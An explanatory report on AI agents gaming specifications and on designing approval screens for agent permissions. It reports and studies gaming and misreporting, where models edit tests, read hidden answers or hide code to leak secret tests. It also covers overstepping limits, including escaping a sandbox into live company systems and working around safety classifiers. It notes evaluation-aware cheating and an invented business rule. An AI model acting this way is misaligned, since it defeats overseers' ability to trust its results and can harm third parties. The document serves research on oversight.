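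Language models now produce similar results in ordinary software work. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser that sped up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test values predictably, so the program kept only the starting number and recalculated each value when asked. To catch this, an approver would have had to notice that the requirements didn't include keeping what users put in. Krentsel and colleagues say that few people would think to write this down, and that they hadn't either.

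*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes a subtler case. OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a script timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the script's memory for that answer, returned it, and disabled the function that made the timing accurate. To prevent this, the person approving the test would have had to notice that the answer was already in memory when the timing began, and that the program could reach both the answer and the clock.

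METR had tested its tasks on people and other models to make the tasks hard to cheat on. On its broader set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks where it could see the whole scoring function, and it cheated in every run of one of those tasks. Seeing the scoring code may have given o3 the idea to cheat, but those tasks may also have been harder.

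By June 2026 the problem was large enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes with 50% reliability. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. To prevent this, whoever approved the set-up would have had to realize that a submission could carry information out of the test system as well as into it.

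A month later, an OpenAI model working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its closed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's answers. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the task rewarded obtaining solutions but didn't state that the model had to work them out inside the environment. The evaluators had also wrongly assumed that the environment was sealed. An approver would have had to notice both the missing requirement and the false assumption about the environment.

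### How often it happens

Researchers can measure this behaviour more cleanly by introducing the fault themselves. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the description must fail such a test, so any pass shows that the AI system cheated.

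GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks based on repairs to real software when one test had been altered, and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of shorter puzzles with one altered test. Models edited the tests, wrote special code for the exact inputs being tested, or redefined "equals" so every comparison came out true. A person approving the tests would have had to spot one wrong expected value among many right ones.

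These rates measure how models behave when a specification contradicts itself, not how often real specifications contain contradictions. Real tests also have many faults. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of a widely used, human-screened benchmark in which 7.8 percent of the repairs accepted as correct failed the original developers' tests.

This problem may also get worse as the work gets longer. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents a description and a set of visible tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that combine the features. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Some of this gap is probably ordinary bugs, since features can fail together even when the agent isn't gaming the tests. An approver who relies on the visible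 tests is misled either way, and longer programs are harder for people to read.

### Why a search finds what a reviewer misses

Optimisation makes small gaps matter. Suppose a specification permits a vast number of behaviours and 0.1 percent of them are exploits. A careful reviewer imagines or inspects 20 permitted behaviours at random. The chance that at least one is an exploit is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent.

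So 98 percent of such reviewers would see nothing wrong. A reviewer would need to look at about 3,000 behaviours to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit.

A computer can try thousands of candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

| Candidates tried at random | Chance that they include an exploit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A search returns the highest-scoring solution it has tried, so if exploits score higher than honest solutions, it will return an exploit whenever it has tried one. How well exploits score therefore matters much more than how rare they are, and they often score very well. For example, when programs are scored on speed, one that looks up the answer will beat any program that calculates it.

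Real agents use feedback to guide their search. Krentsel and colleagues point out that an agent learns more about what the evaluator rewards from every failed test, error message and benchmark score. Even a model that makes only one attempt may have learned its habits in training that gave it this kind of feedback.

The office manager is partly protected because her rule has no score to maximise. But if she told the agent to free as much space as possible, it would have a reason to target the largest files the rule allowed, which might well be video testimonials.

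Reviewers should therefore look at the highest scores first. METR did this on tasks with open-ended scores, inspecting any run that looked too good. This isn't enough on its own, because many attempts to cheat fail and leave an ordinary score. When METR compared this method with an AI monitor on one older model's runs, both found the same two cases, the monitor alone found two more, and checking high scores found one that the monitor had missed.

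### Contracts that leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that blaming the engineers and adding the missing sentence misunderstands the problem, which economists and lawyers know from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world, and almost no contract comes close. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200" looks complete, but the parties presumably didn't mean the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

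People leave contracts incomplete partly because they can't imagine every situation, and thinking through the ones they can imagine may not be worth the time. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court. They also sometimes leave a question open deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to most of these reasons when people write objectives for AI, and conclude that faulty objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs to list.

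Adding more tests can also backfire. Economists have shown that if a school pays teachers by exam results, they may spend more time on exam practice and less on things harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. An approver who adds ten more measurable conditions might likewise draw an agent's effort away from whatever the conditions don't measure.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because much of what binds the parties isn't in the text. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because courts, reputation and shame all discourage breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase.

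METR's human testers behaved like the worker. They earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. (A few started their clocks late, so people may simply have had easier ways to cheat.)

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think engineers can solve this by giving the robot a fixed list of norms. Breaking a vase is acceptable if the boxes the robot is carrying contain equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can consult the norms around them as a person would.

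### Treating an objective as evidence

If nobody can state an objective completely, an agent could treat the stated one as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer chooses an objective that works well in the situations she has in mind. In the paper's example, she expects a robot to cross dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava. Because her maps have no lava, a heavy penalty for it would not have changed the robot's behaviour on them, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that lava is safe.

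Let *w* be a guess about what a person wants and *r* the rule she chose. The method combines

P(*w* | *r*) ∝ P(*w*) × P(*r* | *w*) and P(*r* | *w*) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*).

Here *V* measures how good the rule's results are, judged by *w*, in the situations she had in mind. *β* measures how reliably she picks good rules, and when it is zero she picks at random.

Suppose the office manager was thinking only of an old project folder that held four leftover test files and three reports. She could have approved either "delete names that begin with 'test'" or "delete everything". Deleting an unwanted file is worth 1, and deleting a report she wants is worth −1. *β* is 1. The agent starts with three equally likely guesses about her wishes.

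| What she might want | *V* of the "test" rule | *V* of "delete everything" | Chance she picks the "test" rule | Probability once she has picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reports; certificates can go | 4 | 1 | 95.3% | 48.8% |
| Keep reports; losing a certificate costs 100 | 4 | 1 | 95.3% | 48.8% |
| Delete everything | 4 | 7 | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Her choice of the "test" rule nearly rules out the last guess. It can't separate the other two, because the folder contains no certificates. If the agent later finds a certificate elsewhere on the drive, the average value of deleting it is

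0.512 × 1 − 0.488 × 100 ≈ −48,

while leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent should keep the certificate, although the rule matches it.

In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way and planned for the worst plausible case entered lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. This worked even when the designer had given the robot no way to label lava. But the designers were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model fits the mistakes of real people.

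An approver would soon notice that a robot using this method avoids everything its designer didn't consider, including pleasant surprises such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask follow-up questions. The method also works only if the agent gives some probability to something close to the truth. The table above helps meet this condition because one of its rows already mentions certificates.

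The agent must also know which situations the person had in mind, and a log of approvals rarely records them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gets more of this information by having a designer write a separate objective for each of several environments, then combining the objectives. Similarly, the manager could approve one rule for the project folder and another for the sales folder.

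### Models that understand and cheat anyway

Many people would reply that these worries apply to an earlier kind of AI. Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of a race, a current language model can explain why people race and why nobody should knock over a vase, and can probably tell that a file called "test certificate boiler" matters to someone. If it can infer what people mean, it needn't follow a faulty specification to the letter.

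Models can often infer what the user meant, but o3 still planned its trick with the graphics program. When METR asked it ten times afterwards whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes".

METR also varied the instructions on another task, running each version 20 times, and Rogero reproduces the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. It did so in 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, and in 70 percent when METR told it that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but no version came close to stopping the cheating.

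Zhong and colleagues had more success. In their strictest prompt, they told models to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description, and not to write code just to pass the tests. In a separate trial, they also let a model end the task by flagging it for a person.

| Change, on tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loosest prompt, short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
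| Strict instead of looser prompt, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of looser prompt, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and flag, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag, software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models. For the OpenAI models, it worked far better than METR's appeals to honesty, perhaps because it gave them something else to do when they couldn't succeed. It also only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only helped with models that mainly edited them, but not with those that wrote special code for each test.

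These models are old, but some newer ones behave no better. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its hacking exercises. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models asked about their actions described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the limits of the exercise, but in other cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. So a failure to understand the purpose doesn't explain all of the cheating.

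Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat less. In *SpecBench*, smaller models had larger gaps, while AISI found no clear trend. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time. It found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but included only nine ambiguous problems.

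Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models programming problems in an environment with no answers to find. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, first in the project's history and then across the whole file system, mostly on the hardest problems. A better model solves more problems honestly, so its average cheating rate can fall even if it cheats just as often on the problems it can't solve. People also tend to give better models harder work, which could push the rate back up.

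Low cheating rates can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across a benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model. But in one environment, its rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent when the prompt included a sentence saying that the benchmark measured behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did this work in a few days and calls it tentative. If the finding holds up, a low cheating rate in tests would be weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it works on someone's files unobserved.

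### Acting on a guess

An agent that tries to serve a specification's purpose instead of following its exact wording can guess wrong. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. Nobody asked for this rule, and although it sounds sensible, a customer who returned two identical items would lose a refund.

An AI system may also have to guess what it has permission to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. But in rare cases Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases, together with a few in which the model started helper agents without permission checks, made up fewer than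 0.01 percent of monitored completions, which could still mean up to 100 in every million.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a related mistake in Anthropic's security tests. In three of 141,006 runs, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the systems of three real organisations. The instructions given to the models said there was no internet access. The models should have stopped when what they found contradicted this, but they treated it as part of the exercise.

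Making an agent less literal need not make this kind of error more likely if the agent uses its idea of the purpose only to do less than the text allows, never more. As with consent, weak evidence is enough for leaving a boiler certificate alone but not for deleting an "old_test" file without asking. The manager has to answer more questions, but a wrong guess about her wishes then causes a delay rather than the loss of a file.

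Software outside the model can enforce part of this arrangement by blocking any deletion that the approved rule doesn't match. But a check based only on the rule can't identify matching files that she would want to keep, so she depends on the model to notice them and stop.

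## Screens that show what a permission would allow

The office manager was thinking about files when she approved a rule, so an approval screen could show her which files the rule would delete before she approves it. Researchers have tried roughly this kind of display since at least 2005, mostly for file and photo permissions, and some prevented many mistakes. But a list of files can also mislead her if it leaves out what else the agent could delete, or if one program produces the list and another deletes the files.

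### Conditions for a faithful display

An approval screen is a faithful display if it meets four conditions, each of which someone can test.

1. Software computes the display from the same rule or permission that it will enforce. A tester can change the enforced rule from 90 days to 60 and see whether the list on the screen changes too.
2. The display separates what will happen from what could happen. If a tester gives the agent a broader right but leaves its plan alone, only the second part should change.
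3. The display omits no material consequence, in roughly the sense that courts use for risks a doctor must disclose. A tester can put a payroll file among the matches, or switch off the recycle bin, and check that the manager would see it.
4. Readers answer questions about it correctly. "Will the boiler certificate exist tomorrow?" is a better question than "Do you understand?", because people who misread consent forms also felt well informed.

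The last two conditions conflict, since every extra line makes the screen more complete but harder to read. Somebody also has to decide what counts as material. Yan's four categories (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information) would make a reasonable first checklist, but planted consequences only test for the kinds of harm that the tester thought of.

### One run and every possible run

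The obvious screen, a preview of what the agent is about to do, doesn't show everything the agent is permitted to do. Here the preview would list 412 deletions, but the permission covers 9,600 files, so if something goes wrong the agent may do things the preview didn't include. A preview without payroll files doesn't show that the payroll files are safe. People made a similar mistake in the grid games when they drew a few winning routes and concluded that a specification allowed no losing ones.

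Showing everything the permission allows is no better. An agent that can delete any combination of 9,600 files has 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible outcomes, a number with 2,890 digits. Even a plain list of the 9,600 file names would make the boiler certificate hard to notice.

It makes more sense to show the planned run in detail and state the outer limit briefly, such as "any file on this drive". Better still, software outside the model can block any deletion the user hasn't approved, and the screen can then be shorter and less alarming.

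### A screen for the shared drive

The screen might look like this if the agent still has permission to access the whole drive. The folders and file names are invented.

| Part of the screen | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| Will happen | Permanently delete 412 files: 372 in Old Project, 31 in Sales, 9 in Safety |
| Matches outside Old Project | "testimonial_harbour_dental.docx" and 30 others in Sales; "test certificate boiler.pdf" and 8 others in Safety |
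| Similar files the rule leaves alone | 6 whose names begin with "old_test"; 3 that changed in the last 90 days |
| Could happen | Until the job ends, the agent can delete any of the 9,600 files on this drive |
| Getting files back | This drive has no recycle bin. The last backup ran on Sunday. |
| Not checked | Whether web pages, scripts or other people use these files |

Ordinary software could produce all of this by counting the matches in each folder, then loosening the rule slightly to find files that fall just outside it. The software doesn't need information about what the manager wants, because she will probably see at a glance that nothing in Safety should go.

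Counting by folder separates the certificates from the leftovers only because this drive keeps them in different folders. If they were in the same folder, sorting by owner might still separate them. Nobody has tested this screen either, so we don't know whether it meets the fourth condition.

### Salmon

There is better evidence for an older screen. The main permissions window in Windows XP listed separate rules for people and groups, but it didn't show which groups a person belonged to or what the rules added up to. Users had to find this information elsewhere and combine it themselves. *User interface dependability through goal-error prevention* (Reeder and Maxion, 2005) compared this window with an alternative called Salmon, which showed the group memberships and the resulting effective permission together.

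They were mainly interested in what they call goal errors, where a person sets out to do the wrong thing. For example, someone makes a goal error by deciding to add a new "allow" rule for Jana when the real obstacle is her group's denial. Adding the rule carefully won't fix that error.

In an experiment with 24 users, Salmon cut goal errors by 94 percent compared with the Windows screen. On one representative task it made people up to four times as accurate. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, at most about a quarter of the Windows users can have got that task right.

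The sample was small, and the fourfold figure is the most favourable one. Still, Salmon worked with the existing Windows permissions, which suggests that a screen can clear up some of the confusion a conflict rule creates, even though the later grid of coloured squares did badly on the Jana task.

### Permissions beside the work

Salmon's users set permissions because the experimenters asked them to, but an approver is usually in the middle of something else. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues (2012) tested whether people notice a wrong permission while doing other work.

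Each participant played Pat Jones, who looks after several online photo albums and gets emails with various chores to do. In one, a friend sends pictures of a group, including Pat, parachuting off buildings, and asks Pat to upload them and add titles. Participants have already learned from an information sheet that Pat's mother panics about such activities and that Pat doesn't mention them to her. The friend doesn't ask Pat to hide the album from the family, so the participant has to think of doing that.

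The site showed each album's effective permissions in one of three places, with 11 participants in each group. When a small grid appeared directly under the photo, people completed 52 percent of the permission tasks without a reminder. With the grid in a sidebar, they completed 30 percent, and with permissions on a separate page, 24 percent. The information had to be where people were already looking, since putting it in a sidebar on the same page was not significantly better than putting it on a separate page.

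When Vaniea and colleagues split the tasks by type, the grid under the photo clearly outperformed the separate page only when somebody had too much access, which is the more useful kind of error for an approver to catch. The grid didn't help people remember the permissions afterwards.

The researchers also secretly changed the permissions on some albums that participants had already dealt with. Most people relied on memory and didn't look again. Seven of the 11 people with the grid under the photo did look on at least one of these tasks, but only one of them completed everything the task required. An approver who accepted a similar plan yesterday could easily rely on memory too.

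This was the second of four experiments on the idea. The other three were less tidy, and *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab* (Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues) describes what went wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Did the display help? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26, in a laboratory | No significant difference | People realised they were supposed to find errors |
| 2 | 33 analysed, in a laboratory | Yes | Some emails hinted at permissions more strongly than others |
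| 3 | 33, in a laboratory | No difference | Many people fixed every error or none |
| 4 | Just over 600, online | Yes, for some displays | Researchers couldn't watch people checking |

In the first experiment, some participants ran through a mental checklist of possible errors at the end of each chore, and a display adds little for people who already check everything. Others saw a wrong permission but left it alone because the album belonged to someone else. The researchers counted corrections, so they recorded these people as not having noticed the error. In the third experiment, people with the grid seemed able to check it so quickly that an observer couldn't tell they had done so.

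The fourth experiment was the largest, and it gave people only two minutes per chore, which is closer to ordinary work. A well-placed display probably helps people who aren't already on the alert, but it doesn't help enough to be relied on. In that experiment, only four of the 62 people who saw the grid under the photo corrected every permission.

### Showing only what changed

If the manager sends the rule back and the model revises it, she shouldn't have to read the whole list again. Change-impact analysis computes the requests on which the old and new policies give different answers:

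D = {*q* : old(*q*) ≠ new(*q*)}.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that does this. In the paper's example, a university lets faculty view and assign both internal and external grades, and the external grades are final. Somebody then adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights.

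Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy permits and the old one did not. Four are requests by a teaching assistant to view or assign internal or external grades. The other four are the same requests by a teaching assistant who is also a student. Half of the eight involve external grades, which teaching assistants should never view or assign.

Approvers don't have to write "teaching assistants must not assign final grades" beforehand. They only have to recognise the mistake when they see it, so the method can bring out conditions they never put into words. But they do have to look at the output. Margrave's raw output was rows of ones and zeros, and Fisler and colleagues said it wasn't yet fit for ordinary users.

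Now suppose the manager complains about the testimonials and certificates. The model changes the rule to skip any name containing "testimonial" or "certificate" and to add old files whose names begin with "old_test". The new rule matches 376 files, but only 48 files are treated differently than under the old rule.

| Files | Old rule | New rule | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimonials and test certificates | Delete | Keep | 40 |
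| Leftovers such as "test_certificate_login.txt", about website security certificates | Delete | Keep | 2 |
| Leftovers beginning with "old_test" | Keep | Delete | 5 |
| "old_testament_reading_list.docx" | Keep | Delete | 1 |

The manager would probably notice the last row, and she may not mind keeping the two files in the second. The three leftovers that a script changed last month don't appear in the table, because both rules keep them. A comparison shows only differences, so it misses any error the two versions share. It is also no more useful than a full list for a first approval, when the "old" policy allows no deletions and the difference is all 412 files.

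Current tools can compare policies without listing every case. Amazon Web Services' *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes software that turns two policies into logical formulas and searches for any request they treat differently. The software classes the new policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The manager's new rule would be incomparable, since each version deletes files that the other keeps.

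In an AWS example, a photo-sharing policy lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, the third of which forbids access to private photos. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool reports that it is less permissive. The third rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

A label like "less permissive" is a warning, but most people would still want an example, which the Margrave tool can supply. In Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, it compares two versions of a conference's policy and finds that only one lets a reviewer read an assigned paper despite having a conflict of interest with it.

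This kind of analysis is already possible for some AI agents. AWS offers a gateway that stands between an agent and its tools and blocks every call that a Cedar policy doesn't allow. A display computed from that policy would meet the first condition, at least for calls that go through the gateway.

### Dry runs, batches and undo

A dry run goes through the job with the destructive step switched off. For the office manager, it would produce the list of 412 files. But the real run may differ from the dry run. If a colleague copies some old testimonials onto the drive between the two, the rule will match those too. An agent that runs on a language model may also take different steps the second time.

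Both problems go away if the manager approves the list instead of the rule. Software would record the 412 files and their versions, and refuse to delete anything else. This works for deletions because the agent can list every target in advance. It works less well for booking a trip, where the second step depends on the result of the first.

The agent could also work in batches. If it deletes 20 of the 412 files at random and then stops to let the manager look, the chance that the batch includes at least one of the 40 mistakes is about 88 percent. If the rule had wrongly included just one file, the chance would be about 5 percent. So a first batch reveals common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. The selection needs to be random because the first 20 files in alphabetical order could all come from the same folder.

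The experiments in which people approved an agent's individual actions or confirmed its intermediate steps give some support for pausing an agent partway through a task, but neither measured whether a pause prevents an unwanted deletion.

Previews and pauses help only if somebody recognises the mistake in time. An article in ACM Queue on human error in computer systems argues that preventing errors, whether by better design or by intercepting them, requires anticipating what kinds will occur, and that people are "too good at finding unanticipated ways to make mistakes". Undo doesn't require anyone to anticipate the error, so the manager can restore a certificate even if neither she nor the system's designers ever thought about certificates.

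But undo only helps if she wants the files back before the undo period ends. If the drive keeps deleted files for 30 days and she first needs one for the boiler inspection next spring, she can't recover it. Undo also has to cover the route that the agent uses. At Railway it didn't, because only deletions made through the dashboard could be reversed. And an agent that is allowed to empty the recycle bin can delete the files permanently. Moving the 412 files to a folder that the agent can't access, and keeping them there for a year, would take a little storage and avoid most of these problems.

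None of it helps with an email, because the recipient can read it before the sender changes their mind.

### The Bybit transfer

On 21 February 2025, employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that such a transfer needed signatures from several employees. North Korean hackers had altered the web page the signers were looking at, so it showed the intended destination even though the transaction they signed sent about $1.5 billion to the hackers.

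The signers read the screen correctly, but it described one transaction and their signatures authorised another. Requiring several people to sign added little protection, because they all relied on the same false description.

The readable display Bybit's employees saw was false, but they also had a safer one on the separate hardware device that holds the signing keys. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers didn't verify the full details there. Checking would probably have been hard, because wallets often show transactions as low-level data that is accurate but that few people can interpret. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that engineers built wallet signing for computers to verify, with much less thought for what people could understand.

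The industry's answer is "clear signing", which *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced as an open standard for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A transaction might contain a code for an operation, followed by two long numbers. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a format for a separate file that explains how to display them. For example, the file can label the operation as a transfer, the first number as the recipient and the second as the amount. The wallet combines this file with the transaction and shows a sentence that a person can read. Ledger, the hardware-wallet company that started the project, says its devices verify this display locally and never modify the transaction.

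This largely meets the first condition. The recipient and the amount come from the data that the person signs, so altering a web page no longer changes them. The words around them come from the separate file, which anyone may contribute. If that file labels a dangerous operation as harmless, the screen will be easy to read but wrong. Bruikman's answer is independent review, with trusted reviewers chosen separately for each wallet. This is an improvement because it spreads the trust across more people and makes it easier to inspect, but somebody still has to check the files.

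Four Pillars, a research firm, points out that the standard doesn't guarantee safety and that coverage depends on voluntary participation. Where no description exists, the person may have to read raw data. The Wilson Center also suggests simulating transactions before signing and delaying large withdrawals to allow time to freeze the money. A simulation would have helped Bybit only if it had run on the data the employees were about to sign, on a system the attackers hadn't altered. A delay could help even if nobody read the screen correctly when signing.

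### Effects that software can't compute

If an agent emails a draft contract to Alice, software can show her address and the attachment and warn that nobody can recall the message. It can't determine whether she will forward the contract to a competitor, so no screen can show literally every material consequence.

A weaker version of the condition is achievable. The screen should show every material consequence the system can determine and list what the system didn't check, as the last line of the manager's screen does. That line needs to be specific, because a general warning that "other effects may occur" would appear on every request and people would soon stop noticing it.

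Some effects inside the computer are hard to calculate too. InfoQ (2026) describes an AWS policy system for agents whose rules can depend on earlier events, such as a limit of $5,000 on total transfers. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule counts only completed transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. If it counts requests, it refuses the third. The two rules differ by one word, but a screen that showed "limit: $5,000" would be accurate only for the rule that counts requests. Cedar's formal analysis also doesn't cover rules of this kind, so software can't compare two versions of them as described above.

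### Who writes the summary

Having the agent's model describe its own plan in plain English would be simpler, but the description may repeat the mistake that produced the plan. For example, if the model wrongly assumed that files beginning with "test" are leftovers, it could tell the manager that it will "delete 412 leftover test files", giving the correct count but still calling the files leftovers. Similarly, in some of the formalised programming problems, the specification and the check shared an error.

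This is a reason to let ordinary software fill in the counts, names, owners and permissions, but not to keep models off the screen altogether. If the boiler certificate were in the Old Project folder, a model might be the only part of the system that could detect that it looks like a safety record. Yuan and colleagues' tool for checking programs divides the work in much this way. The model's comments should appear beside the computed facts, which the model should not be able to reword or remove. Then if the model misses the certificate, the manager loses a useful hint, but the file's name is still on the list.

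## Asking the approver to judge concrete cases

When a screen lists 412 files, the office manager still has to find the ones that don't belong. A computer could do more of that work by writing several rules she might have meant, finding files that those rules treat differently, and asking her about those files. She can easily say whether the agent may delete the boiler certificate, even if she would struggle to check a rule. The experiments on formal specifications give some reason to expect this to help, because people did better when they compared a sentence with a timeline than when they had to think of the bad cases themselves.

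### A run with four candidate rules

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called PICK that works this way. The user types a description, and a language model writes about four candidate specifications. PICK groups any that mean the same thing and compares the rest by looking for a request that one candidate allows and another doesn't. Change-impact analysis finds the same kind of difference between two versions of a policy, but PICK handles several candidates and scores them as the user judges the requests.

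The user sees two cases at a time and accepts or rejects each one, or answers "unsure", which adds no votes. An accepted case counts as a vote for every candidate that allows it and a vote against every candidate that doesn't. A rejected case counts as a vote against every candidate that allows it but not as a vote for the others, so a candidate can't win just because the user rejected cases that other candidates allow. PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against it. It stops when only one candidate remains and has at least one vote for it, or when none remain.

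Suppose a model writes four access rules for "delete the old test files". The agent may delete a file if:

- Rule 1: its name begins with "test" and it hasn't changed for 90 days.
- Rule 2: the same, but only in the Old Project folder.
- Rule 3: its name contains "test" and it is in the Old Project folder, whatever its age.
- Rule 4: its name contains "test" and it hasn't changed for 90 days, in any folder.

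The table gives each rule's votes for and against after each answer.

| Case | Her answer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "test certificate boiler.pdf" in Safety, two years old | Reject | 0–1 | 0–0 | 0–0 | 0–1 |
| "old_test_login.txt" in Old Project, two years old | Accept | 0–2, out | 0–1 | 1–0 | 1–1 |
| "test_results.csv" in Old Project, changed last month | Accept | out | 0–2, out | 2–0 | 1–2, out |
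| "testimonial_harbour_dental.docx" in Sales, two years old | Reject | out | out | 2–0 | out |

The manager's four easy answers eliminate every rule except Rule 3. If all the leftovers are in Old Project, Rule 3 catches the eight files that the original rule missed and spares the 40 that the original rule wrongly matched. But Rule 3 would also delete "latest_contract.pdf" from that folder, because "latest" contains "test". PICK could distinguish the four rules without such a file, so the manager never saw one. The tool can keep producing cases that the winning rule allows or forbids, and a list of everything the rule matches would also help.

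### How well people did with PICK

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on access-control policies and regular expressions, which are patterns that define what text a program accepts. They recruited people with programming experience online and put 50 in each of three groups. The first group chose a specification from a list without seeing any cases. The second judged cases with the list of candidates visible, and the third judged cases with it hidden. The table shows how many people in each group reached the right answer.

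| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: dates (every candidate was wrong) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
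| Policy: firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged cases did better on every problem, but the difference was not statistically significant for variable names or for firewalls and servers. The clearest gains were on the *a* and *b* words, the dates and the accounting policy. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference, which suggests that an approver may not need to read the specification while judging cases.

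Of the 50 people who worked from the list, 13 said they regularly used regular expressions, but none of those 13 got both the *a* and *b* words and the dates right. On the *a* and *b* words, 19 of the 50 chose a pattern that looks right but accepts only words with an even number of letters, an error that a single three-letter word would have revealed.

The result for dates probably makes PICK look slightly better than it is. The right answer there was to eliminate every candidate, which people who misjudge cases tend to do anyway. In the policy study, where a correct candidate was always available, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely as the others to end up with no candidate.

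For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues took their candidate formulas from those that trained people had written in earlier studies, including the one with the coloured lights. Fifty people judged timelines without seeing any formulas or needing to know the logic. They arrived at the correct formula 56 percent of the time, compared with 43 and 44 percent for the trained people, but the difference was significant on only one of the three problems. This comparison also favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula, whereas PICK's users only had to narrow down a set that always included the right one.

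The number of cases judged is known only for this last study. The median participant judged 8 cases to choose among 3 formulas, 10 to choose among 7, and 13 to choose among 9. The studies required four votes in a candidate's favour, instead of the usual one, which probably made the sessions longer.

### TiCoder and the even split

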